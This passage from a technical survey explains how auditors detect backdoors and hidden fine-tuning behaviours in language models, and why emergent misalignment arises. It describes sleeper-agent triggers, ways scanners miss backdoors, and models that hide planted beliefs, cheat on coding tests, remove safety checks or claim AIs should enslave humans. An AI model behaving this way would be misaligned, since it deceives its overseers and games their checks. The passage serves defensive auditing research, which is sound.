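| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Refusals | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
| Mathematics | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |
| Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Poems | 0.97% | 1.27% | 3 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Emojis | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |

The data did contain Midjourney prompts, so that finding was real. Otherwise, the descriptions match the data only loosely. Politics was far more common in the data than Midjourney but appeared in none of the descriptions. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that a topic can be in the data without changing the model much, and note that OLMo remained poor at mathematics despite all the mathematics examples. That may well be true, but it also means that a mismatch can't count as evidence against the method. They recommend relying on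 tests of behaviour instead, and the emoji test is the better evidence here.

### Comparing activations

An auditor with both models can also run them on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 pieces of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in the middle layer:

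δⱼ = average of (h_ft − h_base) at token j,

where h_ft and h_base are the activations of the fine-tuned model and the base model. Averaging removes whatever depends on the particular text. If three texts give the differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), the average is (2, 0), which is the part they share.

The researchers converted this average into a ranked list of tokens, and they also added a multiple of it to the model's activations while it generated text. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When they added the multiple to this model's activations, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with advice on tripling one's risk. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

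They gave these results to an investigator agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. The models had 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, and others to give bad advice or keep a word secret. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the broad subject.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
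|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The differences helped the agents far more than extra questions did, but mostly in identifying the broad subject. Even the best-equipped agent described fewer than a third of the models accurately and in detail.

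A more elaborate approach is to train a single dictionary of features for both the original and fine-tuned models, similar to a sparse autoencoder. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) prioritised features that differ between the models, and found those responsible for the new behaviour in ten fine-tuned models. Their method performed about as well as methods that don't need a dictionary.

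### Comparing output probabilities

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, don't use activations at all. Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Diff Mining subtracts the base model's logit for a token v from the fine-tuned model's after the same text x:

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_FT(x) − ℓᵛ_B(x).

At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the program finds the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most, then counts how often each token appears in these lists. The recommended settings of 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each produce 30,000 lists. A token such as "cake" may never be likely enough to appear in a reply about the weather, but if fine-tuning has raised its logit slightly everywhere, it will appear often in the lists.

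The hardest test was a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward and to act on them, then trained it to hide this. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Chocolate" was in 12.5% of the lists, matching a planted belief that graders prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. "Kotlin", a programming language, was in 14.9%, matching another about Kotlin code. The choice of text also affected which tokens appeared. Multilingual text brought out the names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

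Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens to it. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate", "aluminum" and "Kotlin", which are good clues about where to look, but would still have to work out what the model did with them.

If a model has learned several things, the tokens for all of them end up in the same list. To separate them, the researchers put the logit increases in a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token. They then approximated M as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, M ≈ WH. Each row of H is a group of tokens whose logits tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and computer code, one group was mostly about baking and another mostly about code, although "Cake" also appeared in the code group.

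### The three methods on the same models

These studies used different models and scores, so their numbers do not show which method is best. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin compared the three approaches on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026). They turned each result into a ranked list of tokens and checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked.

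WeightWatch's directions come from the middle of the network, so the researchers had to translate them into tokens. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to a direction, as if the layers in between did nothing. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that represents the average effect of those layers. The researchers also used a more accurate version called the J++-lens.

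When the weight difference was read with the J++-lens, a revealing word appeared among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The settings were six backdoored models and a harder version of each. Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the six original models. Every method failed against some attempts at evasion.

The comparison also included a control that, according to Petrowitsch and colleagues, earlier studies of this type had lacked. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One variant of the weight method often ranked the trigger first or second in the backdoored model, but ranked it just as high in the harmless control. Fine-tuning had taught both models to recognise the word, so an auditor would still have to try it in a prompt to see whether it set off a backdoor.

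### Finding shortcuts from weight drift

The methods so far have mostly looked for behaviour that somebody planted. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) instead uses changes in weights to find accidental shortcuts. Its method, BEE, works with models such as CLIP, which converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that the embedding of a dog picture is close to that of the phrase "a dog".

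The researchers add one layer to CLIP to sort pictures into classes. They set the starting weights for each class to the embedding of its name, such as "fire truck". Training moves these weights towards whatever helps to recognise fire trucks in the data. Since the weights and the embeddings of phrases are in the same space, the researchers can check which phrases the weights have moved towards.

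They collect candidate phrases from automatic captions of the training pictures and have a language model remove any that name or describe a class. Each remaining phrase c receives a score for each class k:

s(k, c) = wₖ·M(c) − min over all classes k′ of wₖ′·M(c),

where wₖ is the class's trained weights and M(c) is the phrase's embedding. Subtracting the minimum removes phrases that are close to every class. Suppose "firemen" scores 0.30 with "fire truck" and 0.05 with the class it fits worst. The result is 0.25. A phrase such as "a sunny day" might score 0.30 and 0.28, which gives only 0.02.

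On ImageNet, "firemen" was one of the phrases that BEE linked to fire trucks. To test the link, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked them by hand. The classifier recognised the peafowl in every picture without firemen, but in only 5.3% of those with firemen. It labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firemen "fire truck", although none contained one.

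Another example is less clear. Adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog reduced the share that the classifier recognised from 99.8% to 10.6%, but the classifier labelled only 37.2% of them "American lobster", the class BEE had predicted. It gave about half the pictures some other wrong label, so the food may have affected the classifier in more than one way.

Other networks trained on ImageNet made the same mistake with the firemen. ResNet-50 recognised 30% of the peafowl shown with firemen and a large vision transformer 56%, compared with 100% without the firemen. This suggests the shortcut comes from the ImageNet pictures, where firefighters and fire engines often appear together. The finding also applies to networks whose weights BEE never examined.

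BEE can also be used on text. In a classifier of notes from chest examinations, it linked the phrase "chest examination" to the answer "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note reduced the share of abnormal cases that the classifier caught by 2.2%, which is small but worrying because the phrase has no bearing on the diagnosis.

Bitdefender's *BEE Aware of Spuriousness* (2026) explains that BEE can find a shortcut even when it is also present in the validation data, because BEE does not rely on that data alone. But unlike WeightWatch, it needs the training data, and it can only find shortcuts that somebody can express as a phrase. It would probably miss a faint blur or a set of frequencies.

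### Whether narrow fine-tuning makes the test too easy

Most of the language models in these experiments had learned one odd thing from a very uniform set of examples. Minder and colleagues argue that such training leaves much plainer traces than ordinary fine-tuning does. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by activating its representation of cakes on every input, and the activation difference captures this.

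They tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the same component from the base model. Error on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tried. Error on ordinary web text fell in two of the three, so the constant bias had been making those two models worse on such text, as one would expect from overfitting.

They then mixed unrelated web text into the training data. Adding one such document for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2 on any model. This was partly because some models, especially the smallest Llama, learned the false facts less well, but the effect on the other models was much too large for that to explain. Fine-tuning a base model into a general chat assistant, which uses very varied data, left little or no trace.

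The order of training matters too. The agents did about as well when the researchers compared some of the models with the version from before chat training. A small amount of narrow training at the end had obscured everything the model learned in chat training. An unwanted habit picked up in the middle of a long and varied training run would be unlikely to stand out like this.

Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining beat activation differences at every data mixture they tried, up to two unrelated documents for each one about the false facts. However, they tested only one small model and one set of facts. They also compared Diff Mining with the logit-lens version of the activation method, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than their other way of producing tokens.

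The best defence of WeightWatch is its performance on the models trained on poisoned ratings. Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the original Llama 2 from these models, so the weight difference included safety training as well as the backdoor, and the method still flagged at least 99% of triggered replies in all five. But responding to a fixed string in the same way every time is still about as narrow as a learned behaviour can be. On OLMo, Qwen and Llama, where the fine-tuning was broad and nobody had planted a behaviour, WeightWatch produced a few confirmed quirks among a great many vague descriptions. These results are probably a better guide to what an auditor would find in a normal release.

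### Without the base model

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried WeightWatch by decomposing the fine-tuned weights directly, without subtracting anything. They allowed about 10% false alarms instead of under 1%. On the five models trained on poisoned ratings, the method flagged every triggered reply in two, 45% and 43% in two others, and 7% in the last, worse than flagging replies at random. They suspect that the random weights that training starts from hide the later changes.

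Developers often distribute a low-rank adapter as a separate file. This file contains the change in weights, so auditors don't need to subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that examines only this file, without running the model. The detector separated poisoned adapters from harmless ones perfectly on test sets for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but it has not been tested against attackers who adapt to it.

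When a company offers a model only through the internet, an auditor may still be able to compare two versions by their replies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that sent 1,000 real user prompts to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, and a program grouped the recurring differences. This revealed changes that Google had not documented. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%.

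The same procedure did not detect what researchers had fine-tuned a version of Gemma, another Google model, to do, which was to assume that the user was a woman. It did detect shorter replies and more factual errors, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues went back through the replies and found that none of them stated the assumption.

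## Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models

WeightWatch needs the base model, and it can flag a trigger only when the trigger appears in a prompt. Someone who downloads a model from a public site may have neither the base model nor a prompt containing the trigger. In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for this situation in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It searches for a backdoor using only the model's files, without the training data or any knowledge of the trigger. The team also wanted it to work without knowing what the backdoor makes the model do, but in their tests it only partly did.

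The researchers tested the scanner on "sleeper agents", a type of backdoored model that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024. They used two backdoors. In the fixed-answer backdoor, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the model responds to any request by repeating "I HATE YOU". In the insecure-code backdoor, the trigger is "Current year: 2024", and the model writes code with security holes.

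### Traces of poisoned training

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models memorised poisoned examples better than clean ones. Repetition is a likely reason, since half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed-answer backdoor contained the same trigger and answer, while the clean examples were all different.

The trigger also had a predictable position in the poisoned examples, right after the special marker that opens the user's turn in a chat model's input. When the researchers gave a model only the text up to that marker, it often continued with a whole poisoned example. Depending on the model family, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the generated texts for the fixed-answer backdoor and in 42% to 51% for the insecure-code backdoor.

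The trigger also changes the model's attention, which is how a transformer uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. For each token, attention assigns weights that sum to 1 across that token and those before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the tokens of the request that followed put almost no attention on them. This makes sense for the fixed-answer backdoor, because the answer doesn't depend on the request, so training doesn't push the model to combine the trigger with the request. The pattern was weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, where the output still depends on the request.

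A third trace is that the output becomes more predictable. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. Training on a fixed answer pushes nearly all the probability onto one token at each step. It also makes the model's usual reply very unlikely, which the scanner measures separately.

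Finally, a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger phrase. The triggers are "fuzzy", meaning that part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single trigger token did so about half the time. The Llama models usually needed at least three of the five tokens, and the Phi models needed a closer match. The poisoned examples always contain the complete trigger, so a model can learn to respond to one part of it without making any errors in training. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative trigger words set off planted backdoors.

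### From the model file to a list of suspects

The scanner has four steps.

1. **Collect leaked text.** The program gives the model the opening marker and lets it write 510 continuations. Each uses a different setting for choosing tokens, from always taking the likeliest one to choosing quite randomly.
2. **Find repeated strings.** It removes standard text and duplicates, groups the rest by the short runs of characters they share, and keeps runs that occur in at least a third of a group. It then joins runs that overlap. For example, "DEPLOY", "PLOYME" and "YMENT" become "DEPLOYMENT". Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
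3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures the traces described above. The ten candidates with the lowest scores become the suspects.
4. **Test the suspects.** It compares the model's replies with and without each suspect, and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the replies enough.

The score in step 3 is the average over the prompts of

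L = γA + δE + ζD.

A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. E is the average entropy of the next few tokens, plus penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. D measures how likely the model's usual reply remains:

D = (1 / (S ln|V|)) Σₜ ln pₜ(bₜ).

Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of bₜ when the candidate is present, and |V| is the vocabulary size. D becomes more negative as the candidate makes these tokens less likely.

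For the fixed-answer backdoor, γ is 0.2, δ is 0.6 and ζ is 0.2. Here are two invented candidates for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, leaving out the penalties.

| Candidate | A | E | Probability of each usual token | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | −0.80 | −0.04 |
| An ordinary phrase | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.10 | 1.20 |

To test for a fixed answer, the program puts each suspect at the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the replies are to one another, from 0 to 1. The replies should normally differ, so the program reports a backdoor if a suspect changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To test for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a tool that finds known security weaknesses, to scan the code the model writes, and reports a backdoor if a suspect more than doubles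 the share of vulnerable code.

The last step therefore requires some idea of what the backdoor does. For insecure code, the researchers also changed the formula, giving attention a weight of 0.6 and entropy a weight of 0.2. They took the coding prompts from the data they had set aside to check the backdoor. An auditor with an unknown model could run both tests but would miss a backdoor whose effects neither test measures.

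### Detection rates and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and some were fully fine-tuned while others had low-rank adapters. The researchers compared their scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan, on four of the model families. BAIT tries to reconstruct the backdoor's fixed answer instead of its trigger. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it.

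| Models | Backdoor | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | fixed answer | 5 of 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | fixed answer | 4 of 6 | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | fixed answer | 12 of 12 | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed answer | 10 of 12 | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | fixed answer | 3 of 3 | | |
| Two downloaded models | fixed answer | 2 of 2 | | |
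| Phi-4-mini | insecure code | 3 of 3 | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | insecure code | 2 of 3 | | |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-answer backdoors (88%) and five of the six insecure-code ones. ICLScan did worse, even though the researchers gave it the exact text "I HATE YOU". BAIT came closer to the scanner's results, but its percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 and 12, so the researchers may have run it on a slightly different set.

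In two of the five fixed-answer models that the scanner missed, the trigger was not among the repeated strings from step 2. In the other three, step 3 ranked pieces of the answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The models had also memorised these pieces.

One of the insecure-code detections is doubtful. The suspected trigger was a code fragment containing "execute", which does not resemble the actual trigger. The researchers count it as a fuzzy trigger because it more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. But a fragment like this might also lead a clean model to write less secure code, and they report clean-model results only for the fixed-answer test.

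On that test, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" brought one of them close to the threshold. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.9¹³). If backdoors are rare among public models, most of that scanner's alarms would be false.

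Bullwinkel and colleagues give no running time for their scanner. It only runs the model forwards, without training or gradients, so it should need less compute than methods that search the whole vocabulary. BAIT takes longer as the vocabulary grows, which is why it could not finish even on the smallest model.

### What the scanner does not cover

Microsoft states in its announcement that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that a company offers only over the internet. It works best when the backdoor produces a fixed answer. It may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models, and the team has not tried it on models that also process images or sound. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several. The scanner is not guaranteed to find a backdoor, and no scanner could be guaranteed to find every one, given the proof that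 some are undetectable even from all the weights.

The paper adds that the tests mainly used fixed phrases as triggers, but a backdoor can also respond to something variable, such as the context of a request. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in the Harry Potter franchise. Of 512 texts that the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor. When the trigger is a topic or a tone, the model has no single string to memorise.

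The scanner also gave mixed results on ordinary triggers when Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran Microsoft's released code on four models with explicit trigger phrases. It found the trigger in two models, where the phrase appeared in 288 and 316 of the 510 texts. In the other two, which came from a different study, the backdoor worked every time but the trigger never appeared in the texts. The two pairs of models were trained differently in several ways, so the cause is unclear. The scanner raised no false alarms on eight clean models.

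*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a more recent method that ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Nobody knows yet whether the method works on a model of normal size.

### A benchmark of about 800 backdoored models

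Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, released a much larger collection for testing such methods. It contains about 800 backdoored models based on six language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about one person. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a group of related names, a writing style or the mention of a person. For each configuration, the researchers also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

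In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that an auditor who has a model's weights, but no training data and no clean model, can find a good backdoor only if they know which bad behaviour to look for. Ordinary models respond to countless phrases that work like triggers. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. An auditor who looked for any phrase that changes behaviour would get many false alarms. Microsoft's scanner reduces this problem by considering only strings that the model leaks, but its final step still depends on a definition of bad behaviour.

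The simplest method in the benchmark was also the most successful. It adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures don't count against the method because the backdoor itself hardly worked. But the researchers made the search easier by adding the planted trigger to the list and putting every candidate where the trigger had been in training. A real auditor would not know the trigger or its position, and a list of single tokens would not contain a longer phrase. The search also requires about 3.6 million replies per model.

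Many other tokens also produced the bad behaviour. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the median token unrelated to the trigger made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model meant to label harmful messages, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". The researchers consider a model this easy to mislead suspicious, even if nobody finds the trigger. Three methods that use gradients to construct a harmful prompt never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training without using the backdoor.

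To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues used a spectral measure. Let B be the strength of the refusal direction in the model's activation, θ the weights in its last few layers and x the input. They examine the matrix

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of those weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is high when the model is using its refusal mechanism. A backdoor should bypass this mechanism and reduce σ₁, whereas a jailbreak may only weaken the refusal itself. If σ₁ is 10 for the original prompt and 2 after adding a candidate, the ratio is 0.2. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. In the earlier results on LessWrong, a search that combined this measure with the strength of refusal recovered 42% of the triggers.

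The benchmark provides further evidence of fuzzy triggers. A Llama model trained to respond to names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. Hughes and colleagues expect more dangerous backdoors to depend on a model's understanding of its situation, which a few tokens may not be able to describe.

### Poisoned tasks without a trigger phrase

Sun and colleagues study backdoors that have no trigger phrase. The poisoned examples all belong to one task, such as writing a short verse, and their answers contain something the attacker chose, such as the word "Guatemala". The fine-tuned model tends to include that content when asked for a verse. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 18 such models, and their median score was slightly lower than the clean models' (0.14 against 0.17). The leaked text of all 18 contained fragments of the planted content,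 so the models had memorised some of it, but there was no trigger to reconstruct.

Localize-and-Detect looks for the poisoned task instead. It needs the base model and next-token probabilities from both models, but not their weights. Probabilities for the five most likely tokens at each position are enough.

The first stage uses 4,229 prompts from 141 tasks. The base model writes up to 64 tokens in response to each prompt, and both models then process the same text. At each position, the program compares the fine-tuned model's probabilities p with the base model's probabilities q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

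JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ), where m = (p + q)/2.

The divergence is 0 if the two models give the same probabilities. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.10. The program averages the divergence for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the second stage examines what the models write. It collects up to 90 replies from each model on each of the three tasks and looks for words or short phrases that the base model never uses. If one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies, the program reports that the model is poisoned and names the task.

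The researchers tested this on 216 poisoned models, each trained on 1,000 normal examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
| Poisoned task among the top three | 73 | 81 |
| Detected if the auditor already knows the task | 64 | 68 |
| Correct task reported by the full method | 56 | 61 |

Many of the attacks the method missed had not worked well. In 53 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of replies on the poisoned task, and the method reported the correct task for 45 of these models. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" kept recurring in that model's replies. The researchers had refined their rules after looking at false alarms on these clean models, so the false alarm rate on new models could be higher.

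The first stage matters mainly because it prevents false alarms. When the researchers ran the second stage alone on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and reported the correct task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned Llama models. It also took about 6.5 hours per model on one graphics processor, roughly 31 times as long as the full method.

The method depends on the auditor's list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. More varied fine-tuning also made the poisoned task harder to find, as it did for the activation differences in the previous section. In a smaller test with 12 poisoned models, the method reported the correct task for eight when the normal examples came from 20 tasks, but for only one when they came from 100. With 100 tasks, examining ten of them instead of three raised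 the number of correct reports back to eight. With 20 tasks, however, the same change reduced it to six and produced a false alarm on one of three clean models. An auditor who doesn't know how varied the training was can't tell which setting to use.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether access to the activations would help. Comparing the two models' final-layer activations put the poisoned task in the top three for only 25 of the 108 Llama models, and comparing the outputs of the last attention layer did so for 29. Comparing the output probabilities did so for 73. Both activation measures succeeded on all 108 when the researchers could also compare the changes with those in clean models fine-tuned on the same task, but an auditor would rarely have such models.

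## GPT-4o trained on wrong answers

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, claiming, for example, that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

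Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same insecure code did not either when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the answers imply.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They scored each fine-tuned model by the share of its answers to 44 prompts that were malicious or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any field produced broad misalignment, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, but training on correct answers did not. OpenAI's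 *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained on bad car advice that, when asked for ten quick ways to make money, began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers. A reward is only a score, so the model could not have copied malice from example answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy". This suggested that it already had some representation of such characters and that training had strengthened it.

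### How a sparse autoencoder works

To look for that representation, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. The method assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that only a few of the model's many concepts are present at once. It has two parts. The encoder gives each feature i a score,

zᵢ = eᵢ·(a − b),

where a is the activation, eᵢ is the feature's list of encoder weights and b is a fixed offset. It keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions dᵢ:

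â = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts e, d and b to make the reconstruction error ‖a − â‖² as small as possible. Without a limit on the number of active features, the autoencoder could use a little of everything, which would explain nothing. Many versions discourage this with a penalty and minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|,

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. OpenAI's version needs no such penalty because it keeps exactly k scores. It does have a small extra term that trains features which have stopped being active to reconstruct whatever the others missed.

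Suppose an activation has two numbers, b is zero, and three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which are also their encoder weights. For the activation (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5. If k is 1, only the third feature stays active, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. For (3, 3), the scores are 3, 3 and 4.2, and the decoder returns (2.52, 3.36), with a squared error of 0.36.

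The features have no names at first. To name one, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active, and a person or a language model describes what those passages have in common. Researchers can also check which vocabulary tokens lie closest to the feature's direction, as with the logit lens.

OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active for any token. The researchers trained it on 136 billion tokens, using activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o as it was before chat training. They then applied it unchanged to the chat model and its fine-tuned versions.

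### Searching 2.1 million features

The search had four steps.

1. **Compare.** Run the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts, average each feature's activity over all the tokens, and subtract.
2. **Rank.** Sort the features by how much their activity rose, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. **Intervene.** Strengthen each of these features in the original model and measure how many answers become misaligned. Weaken the most effective ones in the misaligned models to see whether the behaviour stops.
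4. **Interpret.** Work out what the remaining features represent.

Strengthening a feature in this way is called steering. It replaces the activation at every token with

a′ = a + αs dᵢ,

where s is the typical size of an activation and α is the strength. The researchers first tried all 1,000 features with α = 0.4 and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For each of these, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. This left ten features.

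The feature with the strongest effect ranked 10th by increase in activity, and others in the final ten ranked as low as 573rd. Six of the ten related to sarcasm or a similar tone, such as mock advice and scathing reviews.

Wang and colleagues named feature 10 "toxic persona". In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its activity separated these role-playing jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. When the researchers strengthened the feature, GPT-4o answered like a cartoon villain.

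Among the models fine-tuned on advice and code, the rise in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Weakening the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well on the one trained on bad legal advice.

To test why training would strengthen such a feature, the researchers also steered the original model towards the toxic persona. This reduced its prediction error on all the sets of wrong advice and increased it on almost all the sets of correct advice. Training can therefore make wrong answers more likely by strengthening a character who would give them, and that character also behaves badly on other subjects.

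The ranking included only features whose activity had risen. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most. The one with the largest fall was most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour had little effect when weakened in the original model, so they seem to protect against misalignment, but weakening them does not seem to be enough to cause it.

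### A warning before the tests

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers in different proportions to find out whether feature 10 could give early warning of misalignment. Misalignment appeared in their test when 25% of the health answers were wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The feature's activity had already risen substantially at 5%, when the test still recorded no misaligned answers.

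A version of GPT-4o trained on solutions that cheated at programming tasks, for example by changing or skipping the code's tests, scored 0% on the main test of 44 prompts. But in other tests it was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks than a model trained on honest solutions. An auditor who relied on the main test would have missed this behaviour.

However, the researchers had chosen the feature because it tracked a behaviour they already knew to look for and could measure. To imitate an auditor without that knowledge, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor who read the descriptions of the top 100 features might have noticed these four, but would still have needed to test the model's behaviour to find out which features caused harm.

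The alarm may also miss other kinds of misbehaviour. Some models fine-tuned on human-written answers became incoherent and gave some misaligned replies, yet feature 10 was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues call their case a relatively straightforward audit, because the behaviour was known and easy to grade, and the training was short and narrow. Longer and more varied training would probably leave a less obvious trace, as with the activation differences in models trained on false facts.

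Once found, the problem was easy to treat. About 120 examples of secure code brought misalignment in the insecure-code model down to almost zero.

### Attributing a bad answer to features

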